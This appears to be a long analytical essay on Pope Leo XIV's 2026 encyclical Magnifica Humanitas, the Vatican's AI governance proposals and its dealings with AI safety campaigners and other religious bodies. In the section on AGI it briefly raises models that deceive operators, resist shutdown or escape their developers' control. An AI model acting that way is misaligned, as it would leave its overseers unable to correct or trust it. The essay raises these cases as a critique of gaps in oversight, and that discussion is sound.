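In *Magnifica Humanitas* (Latin for "magnificent humanity"), Leo XIV (2026) argues that AI has put great power in the hands of a few private companies, and that the rest of society must be able to see that power, limit it and help direct it. He signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, and presented it at the Vatican on 25 May.

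The encyclical has an introduction, five chapters and a conclusion, all in numbered paragraphs. In the first two chapters, Leo traces Catholic social teaching from 1891 to the present and sets out its principles. These chapters contain the reasons for most of what he asks for. The third chapter, on technology and domination, contains his main discussion of AI and how to govern it. The fourth covers truth, work and freedom, and the fifth covers war and diplomacy.

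Leo claims only limited authority on practical questions. He writes that social teaching is not a stock of technical solutions or an economic model to set against others (no. 24), and that the Church does not claim the functions of the state (no. 21). He also recalls the view of Paul VI, pope from 1963 to 1978, that no single answer suits every country (no. 26). He is bolder about AI itself, which he says is more than another theme for the Church to study because it challenges the categories of social teaching "from within" (no. 17). Property is one such category. The popes worked out their teaching on property with farms and factories in mind, and it is not obvious how it applies to a medical record, which a company can copy without taking it away from anyone.

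### From tools to power

The argument about power starts from a claim about technology in general. Leo XIV accepts in no. 9 that technology is not evil in itself, but holds that in practice it is "never neutral", because it takes on the characteristics of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it. With a program that sorts job applications, for example, developers choose which past hires it learns from, investors decide how quickly it must make money, lawmakers settle whether a rejected applicant can appeal, and a manager decides whether to overrule it. All of these people affect the result, most of them long before the manager opens the program.

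Leo concludes from this claim that anyone judging an AI system also has to ask who controls it. He does not treat the claim as a reason to reject technology. In no. 4 he calls technology a part of human history from the beginning, and he credits it with large improvements in living conditions.

In no. 5 of the encyclical, Pope Leo writes that states used to guide most innovation, but that its main drivers are now private and often transnational, with more resources than many governments. He quotes *Laudato si'*, Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment, which warned that knowledge and money had given some people "an impressive dominance over the whole of humanity". Francis was writing about nuclear energy, biotechnology and information technology together. Leo narrows the point to private ownership, which he thinks makes technological power harder to "discern, govern and direct" towards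 the common good.

This history is a little too simple. Governments still fund research and buy a lot of AI, and the US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic showed how hard a state can press a company that refuses its demands. But Leo says only that the power is "predominantly" private, and most governments have far less leverage over an American AI company than the US government does.

The word "discern" matters because a legislature cannot regulate a system without knowing what it does and who runs it. Company secrecy is one obstacle, and the technology is another, since even the engineers often cannot explain a particular output. Leo argues that control over data and systems therefore becomes opaque and escapes public oversight without anyone having voted for that. In *Antiqua et nova*, the dicasteries had worried that nobody would clearly answer for such systems. Leo places more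 of the responsibility on the companies that own them.

Power over AI leads to dependence and exclusion. Once a hospital, school or employer has built its work around one supplier's system, leaving becomes expensive and the supplier can set the terms. Leo XIV (2026) spoke about exclusion in his address at the encyclical's launch, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*. He said algorithms can block people from healthcare, jobs and security on the basis of data "tainted by prejudice and injustice". He also described a second kind of exclusion, in which people have no voice when others make the decisions. He raises the same concern in no. 6 of the encyclical, where he observes that some people are competing over the future of technology and others are reflecting on it, while most watch from a distance and hope for the best.

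Governments can also cause these harms, for example when a ministry runs a secret system that wrongly cuts off people's benefits. A large company, meanwhile, can publish how its system works and let outsiders test it. The argument about private concentration is strongest where one organisation has the data, the system and the customers, because those customers lack the information to challenge it and have nowhere else to go. Breaking up a company would reduce this dependence, but the smaller companies could all keep using the same biased records.

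### The remedies and their principles

Leo says in no. 5 that societies need adequate regulation to uphold justice and curb the distorting effects of technological power, but adds that the issue is not limited to regulation. He draws his remedies from the principles in the second chapter, each of which addresses a different part of the problem.

The universal destination of goods is the doctrine that God meant the goods of the earth for everyone. The Church defends private property, as Leo XIII did forcefully in 1891, but regards it as a means of making goods serve people, so owners have duties to those who go without. Later popes applied the doctrine to more than land. John Paul II wrote in his encyclical *Centesimus annus* (1991) that the possession of know-how, technology and skill was becoming a form of ownership no less important than land. Leo XIV extends the doctrine to data, which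 he treats as a shared good.

There is a reasonable case for this. A single patient's record is worth little to an AI developer, but ten million records may be worth a great deal, and no one person created that value. The principle is harder to apply to data than to land, though. Many people can use the same data at once, which favours sharing, but patients could lose their privacy, so access to shared records must be limited. Companies would also argue that collecting and cleaning data costs money, and that they will do less of it if they must hand over the result.

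Subsidiarity is the preference for making decisions at the lowest capable level. Pius XI gave the principle its classic form in 1931, thinking mainly of the state. Leo XIV interprets it broadly in no. 13, where he says that researchers, businesses, workers, teachers, legislators, civil society and religious communities each have their own part of the work. He draws this image of shared work from the biblical story of Nehemiah, who assigned each family a section of Jerusalem's wall to rebuild. Applied to AI, the principle supports participation by the people a system affects and counts against central control, whether by a ministry or a company's head office.

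Subsidiarity also limits what Leo can ask for at the international level. The word comes from the Latin for "help", and the principle has always required larger bodies to step in when smaller ones cannot cope. No town can regulate a company that operates in a hundred countries, and few national governments can do it alone. Subsidiarity can therefore justify an international treaty, but the treaty must leave alone whatever a national parliament or a school can manage. Some of Leo's opponents think any global regulator would itself be dangerous, and they could cite this limit on larger bodies against him.

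The case for legal frameworks and independent oversight rests mainly on the common good, the conditions that allow everyone in a society to live well. In Catholic teaching, the state has a particular duty to protect those conditions. On this view, voluntary promises are not enough, because the company that makes a promise also decides whether it has kept it. The Rome Call of 2020, for example, had no inspector and no penalty for breaking it. An overseer has to be independent of the company and have the right to inspect it.

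Leo also wants elected officials to have the power to delay a technology while they find out what it does, even if they rarely use that power. This is a weaker demand than the pause Tegmark asked the Church to support. Legislatures are slow partly because they have to hear from people who disagree, and Leo treats listening to them as part of good government. In no. 6 he warns that a society that attends only to immediate events will let "the succession of emergencies" set its direction.

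Solidarity and social justice bring in people who could easily be overlooked. Leo asks in no. 14 for assessments of a technology's human and social impact, inclusion of the most vulnerable, and education in how to use digital tools. These requests are mild, but together with the others they would change the usual order of events, in which a company releases a product and the public learns about its effects afterwards.

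Leo's remedies are hard to carry out if his diagnosis is right. If companies have more resources than many governments, a regulator may depend on them for information, computing power and even future staff. A country that slows down may also lose the industry to a neighbour. Leo's answer is cooperation between states. In the fifth chapter he defends diplomacy and multilateral institutions at some length, though he also describes those institutions as being in crisis.

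### Health data, for example

A hypothetical case shows which questions the principles can and cannot settle. Suppose a company agrees to store the patient records of every public hospital in a middle-income country at a low price, in exchange for permission to train an AI system on them. The system works well in the capital, and the health ministry soon uses it across the country to decide which patients see a specialist first.

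Five years later the ministry notices that villagers wait longer than city patients with the same illnesses. The system had learned to treat a long medical history as a sign of serious need, and villagers have short histories because the nearest clinic is hours away. The ministry cannot check this properly because the contract lets the company keep its methods secret. It also cannot easily drop the system, because the records are in the company's format and ministry staff have forgotten how to run the old one.

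The universal destination of goods applies to the contract. The records came from the whole population, often through taxpayer-funded hospitals, so the company should not be the only one to profit from them. The ministry could demand access for public researchers, with strict protection for patients, or a share of the income from selling the system abroad. Subsidiarity applies to daily use. A village doctor who can see that a patient is getting worse should be able to overrule the ranking, and patients and clinics should have had a say in what counts as need. The common good requires an independent auditor, who could have compared waiting times in the first year. A ministry with the power to slow the rollout would have kept the system in the capital until the auditor had finished.

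Under the principle of solidarity, Leo would judge the system's success by how the villagers had fared, and not only by the average wait. The system may well have shortened that average for the country as a whole.

The principles can also conflict. A hospital that serves a small ethnic minority might refuse to contribute its records, fearing that a future government will misuse them. Subsidiarity supports the hospital's right to decide, but the universal destination of goods supports the researchers, who need the records if the system is to stop serving that minority badly. Sincere Catholics could take opposite sides, and the principles alone would not settle the disagreement. Leo XIV expects this, and he writes in no. 27 that social teaching is a process of "shared discernment", not a handbook of rules. That leaves room for local judgement, but it could also let a company claim that almost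 any contract respected the principles.

### "Disarming" AI

Leo XIV's best-known proposal, in no. 110, is that AI must be disarmed. At the launch he called the word strong but "deliberately chosen", saying that the moment needed words that attract attention and awaken consciences. He explained that disarming AI means freeing it from the ways of thinking that turn it into "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death".

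Leo's use of "disarm" covers more than weapons. It applies to a system that shuts poor people out of healthcare as well as to one that kills without human control. He uses the verb even more broadly in the fifth chapter, which has a section on the need to disarm words. In each case, power is used against people who cannot resist it.

Leo compared this with nuclear disarmament, for which the Church has worked for decades. The Holy See ratified the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons in September 2017, on the first day it could. At the launch, Leo said the nuclear case taught that great technical power needs moral judgement and public control, and that AI, "like nuclear energy", must serve everyone. So he does not want to abolish AI, just as the Church can oppose nuclear weapons without opposing nuclear power.

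The comparison with nuclear weapons is less helpful on how to disarm AI. Inspectors can count warheads and measure enriched uranium, and a state can give up its missiles. But the same AI model can help a doctor read a scan and help an army choose targets, so nobody can physically remove "domination" from it. Governments could ban particular uses, such as lethal autonomous weapons, or inspect the large data centres where companies train their most capable models. A treaty could define such policies, whose purpose would be disarmament in Leo's wider sense.

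Leo uses "disarm" so broadly that a campaigner against killer robots, a trade unionist and a critic of social media can all say they want to disarm AI, and a company could say so too while changing little. But because he mentions exclusion alongside death, the broad meaning also makes it harder for a company to claim that its AI is peaceful merely because it refuses military contracts.

Leo discusses weapons in the literal sense in nos. 198 to 200, in a chapter on "the culture of power", after passages on how war has come to seem normal and on force without limits. This placement shows that he sees military AI as part of a wider return to force in international affairs, which a ban on one type of weapon would not reverse. At the launch he reported "very troubling" accounts of increasingly autonomous weapons that are practically beyond effective human control. Here he came close to the fears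 of AI safety campaigners, since he was describing machines that people may be unable to govern at all. But he was concerned with weapons that already exist or that armies are developing, and he did not extend this concern to AI systems in general.

He paired the call to disarm with a second one, telling the audience, "We must build." He recalled the 2017 floods in northern Peru, where he had served as a missionary, and said he had learned there that rebuilding means restoring trust between people as well as replacing what the water destroyed.

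### The absence of AGI

As Field noted, Leo does not mention superintelligent AI, and the terms AGI and extinction do not appear in the introduction or in any heading. He comes closest in the third chapter, where he discusses transhumanism and posthumanism. Transhumanists hope to overcome human limits through technology, and posthumanists question whether human beings should keep their special place. Leo treats both as ideas about what a person is. In no. 12 he criticises the hope of a technology that "promises to free us from all weakness", and his objection would stand even if the technology worked perfectly.

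The omission was probably deliberate, since *Antiqua et nova* had discussed both AGI and human survival, and campaigners had spent much of the time since then asking the Church to go further.

One defence is that Leo kept to what the Church knows. In no. 23 he repeats Francis's view that the Church has no definitive opinion on many specific questions and should encourage honest debate among experts. Experts disagree about when AGI will arrive and what it would do. An encyclical that took a side might look foolish in ten years, and people still read *Rerum novarum* after 135 years. Leo also tells Christians in no. 14 to avoid both "naïve enthusiasms" and "unfounded fears". The harms he does describe, such as an algorithm wrongly refusing a patient treatment, don't depend on forecasts about AGI.

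Another defence is that Leo's principles would still apply if a company built AGI. The questions of who owned it, who could inspect it and who benefited would become more urgent, and he has already said how he would approach them. Some critics of the industry would add that talk of superintelligence makes companies' products sound more powerful than they are and draws attention away from what the companies do now.

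Levin's idea of a scientific consultation answers part of this, because a pope can ask for one without endorsing any forecast. Leo's own text gives this reply some support. He says in no. 4 that nobody can fully predict where new technologies will lead, which makes their long-term effects hard to assess. That is a reason to study the extreme possibilities early. Two paragraphs later, he says it is a mistake to let emergencies set the direction, and waiting until AGI exists to study these possibilities would be an example of that mistake.

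The more serious problem is that Leo's argument assumes somebody always holds the power. In his view, technology takes on the character of the people behind it, so the remedy is to make those people answer to others. AI safety researchers fear that this remedy would fail if a system pursued aims that its developers did not intend and could not correct. Its owner might lose control even if they were public-spirited, open to inspection and bound by good laws. Sharing the system's benefits fairly would not help, and neither would subsidiarity, because nobody at any level could control the system.

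Leo's defenders can reply that the oversight he wants would make such an accident less likely. An inspector with access to a laboratory might notice a dangerous system, and a government that can slow development would have time to act on the warning. That is a fair point, but the inspector has to know what to look for. An auditor checking whether an algorithm treats villagers fairly would not ordinarily test whether a model deceives its operators or resists being shut down. The omission does little harm to Leo's case about concentrated power, which holds with or without AGI, but it leaves a gap for readers who hoped the encyclical would also address what happens when the powerful lose control of their own AI systems.

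### The launch

Cardinals usually present a pope's encyclical, but Leo presented this one himself, in the Vatican's New Synod Hall. The speakers before him included Christopher Olah of Anthropic, who spoke about the incentives AI companies face. If competition pushes companies to release systems early, the good character of the people who run them offers limited protection, and outside rules matter more. That fits Leo's case for oversight. It is also a convenient argument for an AI company, which can use it to blame rivals for its own conduct and keep competing.

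The objection to Olah's presence is that Leo had written a text about the power of private technology companies, and then one of those companies helped to introduce it. Few newspaper readers would get through the encyclical, but many would see a photograph of an Anthropic founder with the pope. No other AI company got the same treatment. Leo thanked the other speakers as a group and Olah by name, "in a special way". Critics who already suspected Anthropic of "pope-washing" could point to the event as a clear example.

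Leo explained the invitation in the same speech. He called it a "great sign of hope" that people could listen to one another "with our differences", and he accepted Olah's invitation to the Church to keep talking. He said the Church has no technical answers and does not want to displace those with expertise. On this account, Olah came as one party to a conversation, and his attendance did not mean that the Church approved of Anthropic or that Anthropic approved of the encyclical. Leo's reported refusal to change the passages on machine consciousness supports that reading.

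This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic bought or shaped the text, but a weaker one to concerns about appearances, because a company can benefit from standing next to a pope who criticises its industry, and may even look braver for it. Leo had spoken that morning of people who have no voice when others make the decisions, yet the only guest he singled out by name was one of the decision-makers. He could have reduced the problem by giving equal prominence to someone affected by such decisions, such as a worker whom an AI system had replaced or a patient whom one had turned away.

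## How far do the Vatican and AI safety campaigners agree?

On 16 May 2026, the day after Leo signed the encyclical and nine days before he presented it, the Holy See announced a commission on AI. Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Czerny warns of ‘new forms of slavery’ in AI age* calls it the Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence, meaning that several Vatican departments take part, and names Cardinal Michael Czerny as its president. Czerny is a Canadian Jesuit who had earlier worked on migration for the Holy See. The commission's task is to coordinate Vatican institutions' work on the effects of new technology on humanity and the Church, according to 24 Chasa's *Ватиканът събра водещи световни експерти по изкуствен интелект*, a Bulgarian newspaper report that draws on the Holy See's press service.

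There was a lot to coordinate, because two dicasteries, three pontifical academies and the Secretariat of State had all dealt with AI by then. Levin had spent months unable to work out whose opinion counted. Campaigners and companies now had an office to write to. The office's role was still undecided in October, when Czerny told a meeting of scientists that it wanted to move from words and ideas to possible policies. "Who should do what?" he asked, according to Vatican News' *IA, llamamiento a favor de las normas y la responsabilidad humana*.

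### The Rome Declaration

The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War met at Borgo Laudato si', in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo outside Rome. It ended on 16 July with the signing of the Rome Declaration, whose full title is "Humanity at the Threshold: A Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons". Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) reports that the Vatican hosted the assembly, which was explicitly linked to *Magnifica humanitas* as a way of putting the encyclical into practice.

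In May Leo had compared what he wanted done about AI to nuclear disarmament. The laureates' declaration treats AI and nuclear weapons as dangers to deal with together. But hosting is a weaker commitment than signing, so the declaration is better evidence of the laureates' views than of the Holy See's.

### "Not fake news"

Leo XIV (2026) returned to the subject on 21 August in *To Participants in the Meeting of the International Catholic Legislators Network*, telling Catholic politicians that AI was "one of the defining questions of our age". On 24 September he told the Pontifical Academy of Sciences that scientists are called to anticipate the dangers of AI and climate change, according to Aleteia's *The future of science according to Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Levin had hoped the academy would run a formal consultation on AGI. Leo's exhortation at its annual assembly was a much smaller step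 in the same direction.

Leo went further four days later, when a reporter on his flight home from Metz, France, asked what the United States and China should do to keep AI from posing catastrophic risks to humanity. "We can't just sit back and pretend nothing is going to happen," he replied, according to The Korea Times' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026). He said that people should take the experts' concerns seriously and that he did not think they were "fake news". He also said that he was not in "panic mode", that he slept at night, and that he was fairly optimistic people could find solutions.

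President Trump had called the idea of AI going rogue a "hoax", so reporters treated the remark as a rebuke. International Business Times' *Pope Leo Rebuts Trump, Says AI Safety Fears Are Not 'Fake News'* describes Leo as criticising people who dismiss the warnings. Leo's sentence ends with an unclear clause about "financial" or other benefit, though he sided with the experts however it is read. He may have meant that people who say "fake news" stand to gain by it, or that they accuse the experts of inventing the danger for gain.

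He had also seen a report that the chipmaker Nvidia was introducing guardrails for some AI models, and he noted that the company had resisted outside regulation. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called safety concerns overblown that month.

The Korea Times reported from the press conference that the Vatican commission encourages discussion and research so that AI does not end up "destroying humanity" or shutting people out of the debate. This is a stronger description than the press service's, which was about coordination, and AI safety campaigners could have used the same words. But it is a newspaper's paraphrase of an answer given on an aeroplane, so it may not be accurate, and the commission's formal task may be more mundane.

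### The meeting of 30 October

Two years and six days after Tegmark asked the Church to argue for a pause, he returned to the same building, the Casina Pio IV in the Vatican Gardens. This time the Pontifical Academy for Life and his organisation, FLI, hosted a day called "The Future of AI: A Dialogue Between the Vatican and the Scientific World", so that researchers could talk directly to Czerny's commission.

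Czerny and Sister Helen Alford, president of the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, opened the day. Alford warned that technological and economic power was concentrating in a few hands, and argued that social justice must guide a technology's design from the start. Paolo Benanti, who had signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence, moderated in the morning. The day ended with *Moloch*, a short film about an AI race, made in collaboration with FLI.

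Stuart Russell gave the bleakest warning. He said the leading developers are trying to build superhuman machines and themselves admit there is a large chance that everyone on Earth will die if they succeed. He wanted them to build systems that stay under human control instead. His claim that developers admit the danger is fair to some of them. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but the statement did not include a probability. 24 Chasa reported Russell's warning about deaths in full, while Vatican News concentrated on the change of direction he asked for.

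Tegmark cited technology executives who predict that AI, not humans, will be in charge. He said that with strong moral leadership the Vatican could help steer the technology "onto a better pro-human path". The English wording is from *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons* in Letters from Leo, a newsletter that campaigns for the pope. Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI* presented this as praise for leadership the Vatican was already showing, but Tegmark's sentence reads more like a request, similar to the one he made in 2024.

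Valérie Pisano runs Mila, the Canadian research institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. She was more hopeful than Russell about what AI could do for science and the climate. She thought safety needs both engineers who design systems to be safer from the inside and a society that provides laws, treaties and public policy. She also said AI will never be alive, because it lacks a "living intelligence" formed by desire, doubt, joy and relationships. Leo had written something very similar in May.

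Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, spoke after the other three and published his improvised remarks the next day. In *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026), he agreed with many of Tegmark's recommendations for what the commission might propose, but did not list them. He also agreed with Pisano that people mistake the present course of AI for the only possible one. He agreed most strongly with Russell that the current path is "untenable".

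The two men reach the same conclusion for different reasons, and they probably do not mean quite the same thing by it. Russell fears what will happen if the companies succeed. Marcus has argued for years that systems like today's chatbots are unreliable and that the industry oversells them, and in Rome he stressed that intelligence has many components, such as verbal, mathematical and bodily skill. Vatican News acknowledged that the day did not remove the researchers' differences, but reported that they found common ground on verifiable guarantees and legal responsibility. It added that the aim was not to halt innovation.

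### Leo's five considerations

That morning about twenty participants met the pope in the Consistory Hall of the Apostolic Palace, according to Interris' *IA, il monito di Leone XIV*. Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, told his visitors that they seemed to share "a certain sense of unease" about where AI was going. He said that everyone could see the right direction but people were not doing enough to move in it. He credited the Academy for Life with organising the meeting and did not mention FLI in that sentence.

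He then offered five considerations.

1. The future of AI is not fixed in advance, so people are responsible for guiding its applications, changing them and, when necessary, rejecting them. Those who see only a race forget the people left behind. A reliable system that serves people is worth more than a very powerful one whose consequences nobody can properly foresee or control.
2. Machines are "tools, not persons". To give them rights or legal personhood could hide human responsibility and leave an injured person facing "a faceless entity".
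3. Some decisions must stay with people. Those that affect life, freedom or the use of force need human oversight that is effective, informed and responsible. Leo repeated that AI must be "disarmed", and encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.
4. AI must serve the common good, and those most in need should get a fair share of what it brings.
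5. The ethical principles are mostly known already. What the world lacks is institutions to apply them, above all international ones, with shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability. Leo called this challenge "perhaps the most urgent".

The English and Italian texts of the third point differ. In English, the language Leo spoke in, a person is "placed on a target list". The Italian refers to a list of suspects, which could be a police list as easily as a military one.

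### Slowing down, or stopping

In the encyclical, Leo wants political involvement "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating", so that communities can still take part and ask questions. This is milder than the call for "a slowdown of the technology" that the Korea Times reported. Haggstrom, who worries about the risks of advanced AI, quotes the passage in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI* and is delighted that a pope wants someone to be able to slow the technology down.

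But wanting to be able to slow or stop AI development is different from wanting it slowed or stopped now, as Tegmark asked in 2024. Leo wants people to have time to deliberate, and they might then decide to go ahead. The Vatican's general support for slowing down also predates FLI's letter asking for a pause. Francis wrote in *Laudato si'* in 2015, eight years before the letter, that "we do need to slow down". The Vatican has not adopted the call for a pause.

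The Vatican has not called for a prohibition on superintelligence either. Leo said in October that people must sometimes reject *applications* of AI. A government can reject an application, such as a system for choosing targets, while allowing the underlying research to continue. The campaigners want governments to act before anyone builds superintelligence, because they think it may be too late to reject anything afterwards.

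Leo's first consideration, that a controllable system is worth more than a powerful one nobody can control, partly supports the campaigners. If superintelligence would be uncontrollable, a ban looks reasonable. That condition is a technical forecast, which Leo has been careful not to make, though he warns in no. 98 of the encyclical that statements about AI go out of date quickly. Haggstrom reads that paragraph as a warning against assuming that tomorrow's AI will resemble today's.

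The Vatican has moved a little towards the campaigners on extinction, but less than September's headlines suggested. The dicasteries had already written in *Antiqua et nova* that the danger to humanity's survival deserved serious attention, and Leo repeated that judgement more warmly and more publicly in his remarks on the plane. A month later, speaking to an audience that included Russell and Tegmark, he made five points, none of them about extinction.

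He had just said that the danger is real, and he seems to regard it as one of the problems that good institutions would deal with. But Russell sees it as the reason to change course in the first place.

### Institutions and weapons

Both sides want binding international rules, and the Church called for them long before the campaigners did. John XXIII asked for a worldwide public authority in his 1963 encyclical *Pacem in terris*, and Francis asked for a treaty on AI in December 2023, before Tegmark had spoken at the Vatican. Benanti said at the October meeting that people had agreed on principles for years. He now wanted binding rules, institutions able to verify compliance, and a person accountable for each decision involving a machine. These measures would supply the enforcement that the Rome Call lacked.

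The Vatican and the campaigners agree less about what the institutions would do. The scientists who wrote to Leo in September 2025 wanted a body with enforcement powers. Leo wants people to be able to examine decisions about AI, challenge them and obtain remedies "for any harm caused". This would help the villagers whom a hospital's software had pushed down the queue, because they could complain and the ministry could fix the problem, but it would not help people killed by an uncontrolled system. Leo's wording leaves room for independent overseers to test systems before release, but he has not said which risks they should look for.

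The Vatican and AI safety campaigners agree most clearly on autonomous weapons. Holy See diplomats were objecting to them at the United Nations in 2014, the year FLI was founded, and FLI has campaigned against them since 2015. When Tegmark praised Francis's 2024 speech to the G7, he was welcoming a position the Holy See already held. Czerny returned to it in Sofia on 17 November, during the Geneva conference. Vatican News' *Czerny* reports him as saying that AI does not remove the inhumanity of war and can make a war start faster and feel more impersonal.

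### Legal persons

Leo's remark about tools and persons spread most widely. His post of it on X had more than 1.7 million views by the following Monday, according to Letters from Leo, though a view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen.

The campaigners rejected legal personhood for AI before Leo did, in the scientists' appeal of September 2025. Leo cites the encyclical for his claim about what machines lack, but not for this objection, so it is one of the few specific demands he could have taken from them. He could also have reached it on his own, since the dicasteries had complained in January 2025 that it was becoming hard to say who was responsible for an AI system, and personhood would make that worse.

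The pope's main opponent on the nature of machines is Anthropic, a company that shares many of the campaigners' fears. Christopher Olah of Anthropic said at the encyclical's launch that his team had found internal states in its models that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and that he did not know what this meant. thezvi, in *RTMH*, a long commentary on the encyclical, points out that Olah endorsed the document and then disagreed with its central point, the statement in no. 99 that AI feels neither joy nor pain. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside The Box* (2026) relays a New York Times report that Olah and his colleagues also pressed the pope's advisers to take machine consciousness seriously. At a dinner after one of Anthropic's sessions with religious scholars, Rabbi Mois Navon said that if the models were conscious and worked for nothing, the company was creating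 slaves.

Leo's two arguments are separate, and the second is stronger. Whether a machine has experiences is a hard question, and he answers it more confidently than Anthropic does. But a legal person does not have to feel anything. Companies are legal persons, and people set them up partly to limit what the owners have to pay when something goes wrong. A developer that could pass its liabilities to its own chatbot could avoid paying for them. That objection holds even if Olah is right about the joy and the grief.

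### Workers and the poor

The Church has the older and fuller position here, with 135 years of teaching on wages, property and the duties of owners. The preamble to the campaigners' 2025 statement also mentions people losing their economic usefulness, and Birhane and others raised discrimination in the appeal to Leo. But FLI's main demand is about a system that does not yet exist, and it would not change today's hiring software.

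A pause on AI could also conflict with the Vatican's view of justice, and neither side has worked through this problem. Leo says that justice requires access to the benefits of innovation, including care and knowledge. If a pause delayed a medicine that AI might have found, the delay would harm patients, and poor patients usually wait longest. A campaigner could answer that most useful medical software is far from superintelligence and that a narrow ban would not affect it. This is a good answer for the 2025 statement, but it is harder to give for the pause on AGI that Tegmark had wanted a year earlier, since nobody agrees where AGI begins.

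### Did the campaigners move the Vatican?

The best evidence that outsiders influenced Leo is his own account. At the launch he said that conversations with industry leaders, among them "very troubling voices" on autonomous weapons, had convinced him that AI needed to be disarmed, according to OSV News' *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (2026). In July he told the AI for Good summit, in a message reported by Vatican News' *Pope Leo XIV on AI* (2026), that the encyclical was born of listening to people who work with AI. There is no reason to doubt him, but the voices he singled out came from the industry and were talking about weapons that the Holy See had opposed for a decade. They seem to have made the issue more urgent for him and perhaps suggested the word "disarm".

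The sequence of texts is less flattering to the campaigners. The best evidence for their influence is *Antiqua et nova*, which the dicasteries issued three months after Tegmark's 2024 speech and which has a paragraph on human survival. But a doctrinal note takes a long time to write, and the dicasteries could have found the same fears in any newspaper. The campaigners then lobbied much harder, with Nobel laureates, an appeal addressed to the pope and Levin's letter, and Leo published an encyclical that does not mention superintelligence. If lobbying had been driving the texts, one would expect the encyclical to give the campaigners' concerns more attention than the earlier note did.

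Leo's comments in September came after the appeal and the letter, but also after Anthropic and other AI companies had called for a slowdown, so he could have had other reasons for making them. His October address is even weaker evidence that he changed his mind, because he tied each of its five points to numbered paragraphs he had published in May.

The campaigners have clearly gained access. In 2024 Tegmark spoke at a conference. By October 2026 FLI was organising a meeting with a pontifical academy, its president had an audience with the pope, and a commission of the Holy See was listening to his recommendations. If the commission ever proposes prohibiting superintelligence, FLI will have a strong claim to the credit, since the Holy See's earlier texts on AI contain no such proposal. In November Czerny spoke about war and, in another address, about "new forms of slavery".

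## What have other religious bodies done about AI policy?

Southern Baptists, who form the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published a statement on AI in April 2019, ten months before the Rome Call. More than 70 leaders signed it. The Southern Baptist Convention's Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission describes it as the first faith-based statement on AI ethics. Christianity Today (2019) reported that Russell Moore, who ran the commission at the time, said no issues kept him awake at night like technology and AI.

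Other religious bodies have since written to politicians, taught congregations about AI and drafted recommendations for the G20, a group of large economies. AI safety campaigners paid for some of this work, and FLI helped write part of it.

### Letters and resolutions

In June 2023, delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention's annual meeting adopted the resolution *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*. They called on "civic, industry, and government leaders" to develop, regulate and use AI "with the utmost care and discernment", but did not propose a specific law or name an agency to enforce one. Arkansas Baptist News' *SBC becomes first major denomination to pass resolution on artificial intelligence* noted that the text contained no dire warnings. A member of the drafting committee told Baptist Press (2023) that people's growing use of the technology had prompted the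 resolution.

The delegates also asked users of AI never to exploit others for "unjust gain or the accumulation of power". This was an appeal to individual conscience, whereas Leo wants regulators to deal with the same problem. They ended by affirming that God will bring the world to its end in his own time, and that no invention can usurp his power. A Southern Baptist who takes this literally has reason to doubt that AI could end human history, though he could still expect it to do great harm.

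The best-known evangelical letter is *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), which the ministers Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez sent to President Trump on 21 May 2025 and which FLI hosts on its website. Perrigo reports in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that Rodriguez had spoken at Trump's first inauguration and that Moore, who also founded a public relations firm, had sat on an evangelical board for Trump's first campaign.

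The ministers asked Trump to convene an advisory council, or give the job to an existing body, so that people of faith, ethicists and others without a commercial motive could consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. Trump could have met this small request by adding a few pastors to a committee. The ministers wanted AI tools that cure diseases, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", though they did not ask him to ban such machines. They said of the race to build AI, "There is no alternative. We must win," and wrote that they did not want the AI revolution to slow down.

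These positions are hard to combine, because a country that must win a race to AGI may have to build it before anyone knows how to control it. The ministers do not say whether they would rather lose the race or take that risk.

The letter had 18 signatories at its release, according to Fox News, and its web page now lists 32. They include Doug Clay, who heads the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination, and a man who describes himself as "Christian and father". A denominational leader's signature gets attention but doesn't commit the denomination's members to anything.

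Christian and Jewish leaders signed a joint statement in Rome the same year asking that AI remain under human control, according to Christian Daily International's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. In November 2025, 43 faith leaders wrote to Congress opposing federal pre-emption, which would stop US states from making their own AI laws.

The World Council of Churches, which brings together Protestant, Anglican and Orthodox churches, asked governments in June 2023 to work towards a shared international standard for regulating AI. That is closer to the Vatican's request for a treaty than anything the American evangelicals have proposed. Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, signed the Rome Call in 2024.

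### The Latter-day Saints

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints has concentrated on what chatbots say about religion. In 2025, its leaders added a warning to the church's handbook that AI cannot replace divine inspiration. Its main speaker on the subject is Gerrit Gong, one of the Twelve Apostles who help govern the church.

Gong spoke at a summit in Athens on 26 May 2026, the day after Leo presented his encyclical. Church News' *A vision of the best outcome for people of faith in* (2026) found that the two men broadly agreed, but described Gong's message as more operational because he called for people from many traditions to test AI models continually. At the same summit, Rabbi Harris Bor of the London School of Jewish Studies said that AI's power "is concentrated in the hands of a few but could empower the many".

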